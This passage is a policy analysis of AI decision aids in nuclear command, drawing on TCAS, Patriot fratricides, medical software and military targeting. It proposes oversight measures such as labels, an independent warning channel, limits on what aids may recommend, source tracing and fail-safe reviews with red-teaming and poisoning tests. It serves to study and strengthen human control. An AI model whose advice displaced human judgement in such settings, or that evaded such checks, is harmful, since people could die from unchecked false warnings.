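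German investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on which instruction to follow had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization had already changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not interfere until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

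In 2009 regulators certified an Airbus A380 system that connects TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre itself, although the pilots can disconnect it. Airbus wanted to prevent late or excessive reactions by pilots. Within seven years of the collision, the output, still called an "advisory", had become binding on crews and, on some aircraft, automatic.

The change was justified. TCAS coordinates the advice it gives to two aircraft, so it protects them best when both crews follow it. If one crew stops to weigh the advice against a controller's instruction, the other crew's correct response can become fatal. This reason for obedience does not apply to nuclear warning, because rival states' warning systems do not coordinate their advice.

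### Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can wait for an operator to approve each shot, or fire automatically unless an operator stops it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's friendly identification signal did not register, and the battery had no working link to its headquarters. The crew fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

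On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that batteries were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. One battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

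The first crew had the authority to reject the machine's classification but almost no evidence on which to reject it. In the second case, a setting turned a person's order to prepare into an order to fire. An advisory-only rule for nuclear command would have to cover both kinds of failure.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance. The system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, but coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a system that rarely misclassified aircraft was likely to hit a friendly one eventually. The panel thought the operating method was too automatic for such conditions and called for operators to have more control.

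### Medical software

US medical law tries to define genuine advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from sensors.

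The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this law in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and where it may fail. Software for time-critical decisions remains outside the exemption, because a clinician has too little time to review the basis for its recommendations. The 2022 guidance had expected software to offer a choice of options. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules on otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

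A learned missile classifier would fail this test because it analyses sensor signals, officers must use it within minutes, and they cannot follow its reasoning. In medicine, hospitals can still use software that fails the test, but its developer must meet the device rules. The law also depends on whether a professional *can* review the advice, so the software's status stays the same even if a doctor never does.

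In medicine, advice can also decide, less obviously, how many people look at a case. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In a trial with about 106,000 women, an AI scored the scans in one group, and most of those it rated low-risk went to a single radiologist. Reading work fell by 44 per cent, and screening detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group than in the group with standard double reading. A radiologist still read every scan, and patients seem to have benefited, but most women in the AI group had no second reader because of the AI's score.

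### Conventional targeting

The most disputed evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers reportedly knew that about a tenth of the identifications were wrong. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of those approvals would be errors.

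The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence which account is correct. In both accounts a person approves the target, but they differ on how much review that approval involves.

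A US soldier using the Maven targeting software told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. An official at Central Command, which had used Maven to help find targets in Iraq and Syria, told Bloomberg that a person checked every step that involved AI. Both statements can be true, because a check can be very short. The Pentagon has since used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp.

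### Why advice hardens

Several pressures are at work in these histories, and they call for different responses.

Under time pressure, a machine's advice can decide the outcome even if nobody trusts the machine. If checking a warning takes ten minutes and the decision is due in five, the person can only accept or reject the warning without checking it. This applies strongly to nuclear command, at least in countries that plan to be able to launch before enemy warheads land. Higgins wants governments to use AI to give leaders more time, but governments could respond to the same tool by setting earlier deadlines.

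A good average record makes disagreement look like a mistake. Suppose that a machine is right in 99 per cent of yes-or-no cases and an officer in 95 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right with probability

(0.99 × 0.05) ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84.

If a system is right more often than officers on average, a manager could reasonably tell them always to defer to it, even though the average comes from ordinary cases and the officers may be there for the unusual ones. Developers cannot establish such a record for real nuclear attacks, so the argument for deferring ought to be weak in nuclear command. Thousands of correct answers about harmless events might persuade people anyway.

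People who reject advice can face greater liability if the advice was right. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about 73 per cent of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. A warning officer is unlikely to face a civil jury, but would struggle to explain dismissing an alert that turned out to be real. Following a false alert is easier to defend, provided someone further up the chain stops it.

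Even people who want to check a machine's advice can lose the skill to do so. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI in some of their colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Warning officers who stopped reading raw sensor data could similarly lose the ability to interpret it, and they would have few unusual events to practise on, so the loss might go unnoticed.

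Staff cuts are harder to reverse. In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of about 2,000, according to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. A force that cut the other posts could no longer reject the software's output and do the work by hand. Nuclear rules require people to handle weapons in pairs, but no comparable public rule protects the staffing of analysts who prepare warnings and target files.

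Competition gives governments a reason to accept all of this. Major General Ty Neuman said of nuclear command in 2025 that "we're going to lose" if "we don't think about AI", TWZ reported. Correll wants the military to adopt machine learning for "decision and warfighting advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

Automation could also serve as a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. The case was imagined, but the results suggest that a state could have a reason to give up human control deliberately, and unverified pledges would do little to stop it.

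### Limits that have held

Giving a machine more authority sometimes saves lives. If the Tupolev's crew had obeyed TCAS in 2002, the two aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. Since 2014 many US F-16 fighters have carried software that takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Engineers could test both systems many times, and a false activation usually causes only a brief, unwanted manoeuvre, but neither is true of a nuclear launch.

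Some advisory limits have also lasted. Pilots may not manoeuvre in response to a TCAS traffic advisory alone, even though they must obey the resolution advisory that the same device may issue seconds later. This limit has lasted more than two decades, probably because it is precise and pilots know that a traffic advisory does not tell them which way to go. A nuclear rule could be just as precise, for example by forbidding officers to raise the alert level on a machine's assessment alone.

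Governments can also reverse the drift. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control after the Patriot deaths, and Strategic Air Command stopped alerting bomber crews on the basis of a single display after the false alarms of June 1980. Both corrections came after failures, and waiting for a failure is a poor way to manage nuclear weapons.

The President's authority seems the least likely part of nuclear command to erode. Leaders have strong reasons to keep it, no budget office can cut the post, and even Perimeter left the last step to an officer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fixation on AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats. The pressures are greater in warning centres and planning offices, where the work is routine, the staff are replaceable and most of the pledges have little force. Even a new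 line in a checklist could turn a machine's label from advice into a decision there, for example by requiring staff to send bomber crews to their aircraft whenever the machine's confidence exceeds 90 per cent.

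## Limiting the influence that isolation leaves

A model that is isolated and restricted to giving advice can still influence the people it advises. Governments can reduce that influence by keeping models out of the riskiest jobs and by changing how people receive their advice. There seem to be no published tests of these measures in nuclear command, so the case for them rests on reasoning and evidence from other fields.

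### Choosing where to use AI

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that nobody seriously proposes letting a computer decide to launch, and nobody minds if staff use a word processor that completes their sentences. The difficult cases lie in between. He considers a use of AI less risky if it meets one or more of six conditions:

- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
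- Companies are pursuing the same application or a similar one, so the military can learn from them.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- People can compare the output with a clear ground truth, meaning facts that show whether it was right.
- The rest of the system can keep working competently if the AI fails.
- Independent mechanisms could detect a failure and prevent its worst consequences.

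Lin does not score particular systems, but his conditions give roughly these answers for three proposed uses:

| Condition | Maintenance prediction | Warning fusion | Option generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes, in airlines | Partly, in vehicles that combine sensors | Partly, in business planning |
| Time for review | Yes | A few minutes | Only in peacetime |
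| Clear ground truth | Mostly | For harmless events, not for attacks | No |
| Works without the AI | Yes, if inspections continue | Only if officers keep separate sensor displays | Yes, while planners can still do the work |
| Failure can be contained | Yes, by tests and spare parts | Only before a launch | Only before a launch |

Maintenance prediction does best, although its ground truth is less clear than it looks. If mechanics replace a part because a model predicts it will fail, nobody learns whether it would have failed. They could find out more by testing the removed parts.

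Using AI to combine warning data is much riskier. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 test data for a real attack. Someone had to look outside those data to recognise the error.

Whether AI should generate options depends on when planners use it. Lin would rather have AI help select targets in advance, when people can review its choices, than have it select them in real time. He also prefers using AI for tasks with a measurable result over using it to recommend what a commander should do, which involves complex judgements.

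Lin regards the six conditions as too different to measure on one scale, so he suggests counting how many a use meets. This count could mislead. For example, an option generator used in peacetime meets nearly half the conditions because it leaves time for review, works separately from the planners and has a partial commercial counterpart, yet one of its mistakes could kill millions of people. If the conditions are too different to trade against each other, there is little reason to add them up. It would be safer to reject any use where a mistake could be catastrophic and people could neither check the output in time nor contain the failure.

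### Labels that survive a summary

For the remaining uses, officials could require a provenance label, a record of where a piece of information came from and what AI did to it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes C2PA, a standard that attaches signed metadata to an output so that recipients can verify which system produced it. The signature is tied to a particular file, so an analyst who retypes a sentence or reads it over the telephone passes it on without the label.

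European Union guidelines recommend that large online platforms keep labels attached when users share content, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). This is easy when the content stays the same, but a summary is a new text, so somebody has to decide which labels to carry over.

*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews of scientific literature, has reviewers keep a cumulative record of provenance. They note which data AI filled in, which entries a person checked against the source, and whether the final text came from verified tables or from freer writing. Intelligence agencies could do the same by attaching to each summary the provenance labels of everything used to write it.

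Simple inheritance soon makes the label useless. If AI helped to write a tenth of all reports and each summary drew on 20 of them at random, about 88 per cent of summaries (1 − 0.9²⁰) would carry the label, and officers would stop noticing it.

Labelling individual claims works better. A claim that a ship is carrying nuclear components could have the label "one source, AI-generated, not checked". If two agencies repeated the claim, the label would still show one source. Analysts would need time to maintain the labels, and a language model writing the summary might attach some to the wrong claims. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, mentions a system whose citations were 96 per cent accurate. At that rate, a briefing with 50 citations would have about two wrong ones.

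Readers can also misunderstand a correct label. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) warns that people treat such labels as a guide to accuracy and that the labels are poorly suited to work that humans and AI produce together. An officer cannot tell from an "AI-generated" label whether radar confirms the claim. A missing label can mislead too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which people often treated content without a warning as verified. Agencies could reduce this problem by labelling human work as well. The evidence comes from public media and pictures of faces, so trained analysts may react differently.

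### Telling the decision-maker

One expert told Shaw and colleagues that language models could instantly produce briefings so detailed and polished that a President would assume subordinates had already applied their own judgement. A President with minutes to decide will not read a label disclosing the use of AI, so a briefer would have to disclose it aloud.

The briefer could state which conclusions depend on a model, who has checked them and what evidence would remain without the model. The remaining evidence matters most, because a President can act on "without the model, we have one infrared detection and no radar track" but not on "AI helped with this assessment". A thirty-second statement would take up about 3 per cent of a 15-minute decision period.

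Disclosure fails if the briefer does not know that a model was involved. It can also become a routine statement that nobody listens to, or lead a President who distrusts AI to dismiss a true warning. Disclosing AI use earlier, to someone with time to investigate, would help more. The same review of open-source intelligence cites Mukhopadhyay and Luther, who want human checkpoints before AI-generated intelligence reaches decision-makers.

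### A channel without machine learning

Officials could also keep one warning channel free of learned components, from the sensor to the display. Lin's condition that a system should work without its AI lends some support to this idea, although he does not propose a separate channel. Existing warning programs are mostly rule-based, so the United States could keep some of them in service instead of building something new.

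The independent display should go to someone who has not yet seen the model's assessment, because the benefit could be large. In the earlier example, a shared model caused a double false alarm in about 1 of every 9,900 events. If an independent channel gave a false alarm in 1 event in 1,000, all three would falsely indicate an attack in only about 1 event in 10 million. But if seeing the model's label first led officers to read the independent display as an attack in 30 per cent of the double false alarms, the figure would be about 1 in 33,000.

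This channel would cost money for old software, spare parts and a second group of trained officers. It could also lose its independence without anyone noticing, for example if a contractor added a learned noise filter to the radar. If leaders believed a warning only when all the channels agreed, they would dismiss any attack that the extra channel missed. A safer rule might let disagreement delay a response and prompt further checks, but not cancel the warning.

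Using different models is a weaker version of the same idea. For military AI that controls forces, Torges recommends containment, which includes avoiding a vulnerability that every system shares. For AI that gives advice, this could mean that the warning centre, the intelligence agencies and the President's staff use models from different developers, trained on different data.

Finding out whether such models fail differently requires a lot of testing. If each makes an error once in 1,000 cases and they share a tenth of their errors, testers would need about 100,000 realistic cases to see ten joint failures. Buyers may also regard disagreement between models as a defect and ask developers to adjust them until they agree, which would remove the reason for having more than one.

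### Limiting what an aid may recommend

A warning aid could be allowed to report that infrared sensors show five hot objects and radar shows none, but not to display "attack" or propose a response. Engineers could enforce this with a cross-domain guard that passes only a fixed list of statements. A document from Britain's civil nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, similarly calls for monitors that limit AI systems.

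Congress could set broader limits. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June 2026 to ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. A ban is easier to state than a standard of good advice. However, unless its drafters distinguished between proposing targets and removing mistaken ones, it might also exclude a program that compares target records with new satellite images. Such a program could have caught an error like the one at Minab.

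It is unclear how much influence such limits remove. The assessment in Tao's nuclear crisis experiment included both a 67 per cent chance of attack and a recommendation to strike, so the results do not show how many people would have launched after seeing only the percentage. An aid limited to facts can still influence officers through which facts it displays. Officers who find it unhelpful may ask a less restricted model on another computer.

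### Buying time to decide

More time would make several of the other measures work better, because officers could wait for radar data, question an analyst or trace a claim to its origin. Lin argues that officials cannot judge the risks of AI in nuclear command separately from a country's forces and doctrine. Leaders may feel pressure to launch missiles in silos before an attack destroys them, so a false warning would put less pressure on the leaders of a country that had given up those missiles. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give them up, and doing so would be a very large change to make for the sake of better checking.

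Officials could start with an easier rule requiring that time saved by AI be used for review. If a model assembled the warning data three minutes faster, the conference would have three more minutes for review. But commanders could later shorten the schedule without anyone outside knowing.

Time also helps only if somebody uses it to check, as the uncorrected record of the school in Minab showed. Slow reviews have risks too, since staff who have seen months of reliable output may skim the next report, and each may assume a colleague has read it properly.

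### Tracing a warning back to its sources

The critical-signal analysis that the Department of the Air Force requires starts at human intent. Besides listing the components on the signal's path, it must show the effect each could have on the signal and what protects the signal. Officials could extend this analysis upstream, from the person to the information behind the decision:

1. Name the decision and the person who makes it.
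2. List everything that person saw or heard that bears on the decision, then the sources of each item, and so on.
3. For each source, ask whether a plausible error would change the decision.
4. Record what would expose that error in time.

In a hypothetical case, an aid that combines infrared and radar data displays "probable attack, 94" at 3.10 a.m., and a warning officer has two minutes to tell a conference whether an attack is under way. The officer also has a radar display, a checklist and the previous evening's intelligence summary, which reports that the adversary's missile submarines have left port.

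The analysts need a way to describe how good the records are. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) offers a scale from T0, where no record exists, through T1 (informal notes), T2 (some prompts or excerpts) and T3 (full logs and intermediate versions) to T4, where others can verify the record independently. The trace might begin like this:

| Source | Could an error change the officer's report? | What would expose it within two minutes? | Record |
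|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's label | Yes | The radar display | T4 |
| Infrared data | Yes, through the aid | The radar display | T4 |
| The aid's parameters | Yes | Nothing directly | T3 |
| Radar display | Yes | A call to the radar site | T4 |
| Intelligence summary | Yes, by making an attack seem likely | Nothing, if its authors have gone home | T1 |
| Checklist | Yes | Nothing, but staff can review it in advance | T4 |

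Tracing one step further upstream could change the result. Suppose the analysts find that the radar display gets its tracks from the same processing program as the aid. An error in that program would affect both, so the display would no longer be an independent check on the label. The best reason to do the trace is to find such connections, which could go unnoticed even if each system passed its own tests.

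The trace then becomes harder to continue. Developers may have trained the aid on two million real and simulated events. They can list the training files, but they cannot say what each event contributed to the score of 94. An analyst tracing a critical signal rarely has this problem, because engineers designed each component to have a particular effect.

Tracing the intelligence summary's sources leads outside nuclear command. The summary might draw on 20 reports, some of which analysts wrote with language models trained on vast amounts of internet text. At that point the record is T0. The officer also has sources that no system logs, such as the evening news and five years of experience with the aid. A President's unlogged sources would include the false social media posts and deepfakes that worried some of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed.

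Some paths of influence are circular. If developers retrain the aid on past assessments by officers who relied on it, its earlier outputs affect its new training data.

Even without loops, the number of items to trace grows quickly. If every item had five sources, the trace would contain 5 items at the first level and 3,125 at the fifth, for a total of 3,905 across all five levels. By comparison, the US NC3 system has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*.

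Analysts therefore need a rule for when to stop tracing sources, similar to the Air Force's impact test, which excludes components that cannot meaningfully affect a critical signal. They could stop at a source if an error in it would not change the decision, or if someone can check it in time against evidence with a different origin. They would list as unresolved the other sources they cannot trace further, which in this example include the aid's parameters and the intelligence summary. Officials could then give the officer a radar feed that bypasses the shared program, and require the summary to state where the claim about submarines came from.

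The stopping rule has a weakness, because two errors that are harmless separately may together change a decision. Twenty minor sources form 190 pairs, and nobody could test them all with real officers. The trace can find shared origins, but it cannot rule out a dangerous combination. It would also be far too slow during an alert, so analysts would have to complete it in peacetime and repeat it when software, data or procedures changed.

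### Fail-safe reviews and official action

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are periodic checks of its weapons and related systems for ways they could allow accidental or unauthorised use. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. She argues that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, or that engineers can adequately test a technology. She also wants reviewers to look beyond command and control to intelligence analysis, targeting and the wider information leaders receive.

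There are American precedents. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes a review led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Her committee heard outside experts, used red teams (people who look for weaknesses as an adversary would) and considered dissenting views. The committee examined whether to put coded locks on nuclear weapons at sea, and the Navy's missile submarines had such locks by 1996 or 1997. Little is publicly known about what happened to most of its other work.

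Congress required another independent review in its defence act for fiscal year 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, it was to cover the weapons, NC3, and the systems for warning and attack assessment. Its scope was wider than that of the four surety standards. The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, but NTI reports no findings about AI.

The Federation of American Scientists has published a more specific proposal, written by a policy fellow. Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, would write a standard method for assessing AI risks in NC3 and warhead maintenance. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. They would:

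- measure how often a model invents false information, using data close to those it would handle in service;
- test whether operators rely on it too much, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- attack the model and its operators with known methods, such as poisoned training data.

The proposal would also give DARPA and the digital office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Defense and Energy Departments coordinate decisions about the arsenal. Its testing of tired operators is a particular strength, because a model's accuracy does not show how people will use it. But the proposal sets no pass mark, so officials could complete every test and still disagree about whether to field the system.

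The Pentagon does not seem to have adopted the federation's method or announced an AI-focused fail-safe review, but Congress has been considering related rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would bar AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. The draft left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting, but it would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Those records would help an upstream trace if the rule also covered planning tools whose output people enter by hand. A separate Senate bill would introduce reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

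### Objections

All this would add work for offices that are already short-staffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees responsible military AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February. The Senate draft would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work in a year when the proposed budget would cut that office by two-thirds.

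Cost is a weak reason to avoid the work. If tracing each of 200 components took 50 working days, the work would take 10,000 days, or about 45 years of one analyst's time. That would cost little compared with a nuclear modernisation programme expected to cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. Expertise is harder to find because, according to NTI, the developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

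Restrictions could also keep out tools that make nuclear weapons safer. Agahi points to software that could recognise a faulty sensor, and Lin thinks AI could strengthen human control. For example, the Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties, and software could flag signs of financial trouble or misconduct for a human reviewer. This is a good argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against labels or a separate warning channel, which leave the tool in place. The benefits for decisions are also unproven. The review of AI in open-source intelligence and cyber investigations found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

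A more worrying objection is that safeguards could make people trust bad advice. An officer may find a label more convincing because it comes with a signed log, even though a fully traceable process can still produce a wrong answer. A fail-safe review could give a government similar false confidence, and outsiders would have trouble correcting this because most of the 1992 findings and recommendations are still classified. The mistake would be less likely if reviewers had to report, at least to Congress, what they could not trace or test.

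Finally, no country can confirm that its rivals have taken the same precautions. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but Lin points out that they cannot show what software a command centre runs. Inspectors would have to examine the code in use, and a government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that countries should not rely on agreements to forgo military AI. A feature in Arms Control Today argues instead that cooperative security agreements must turn human control into working safeguards.

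Lin's objection is strong for capabilities that threaten a rival, such as AI that finds hidden submarines, because a country that gives them up alone may lose an advantage. It is much weaker for safeguards on a country's own warning system, because no government benefits from starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Each government therefore has reason to adopt labels, separate channels and reviews whatever the others do. NTI presents fail-safe reviews as a step each state can take without negotiation, and it has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

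A country would still be exposed to false alarms in a rival's system. The public part of the 1992 report identified joint work with Russia on timely launch warning as one way to reduce risk. Shared sensor data would give each side evidence from outside its own models, but a government that feared an attack would have good reason to doubt data from the suspected attacker.
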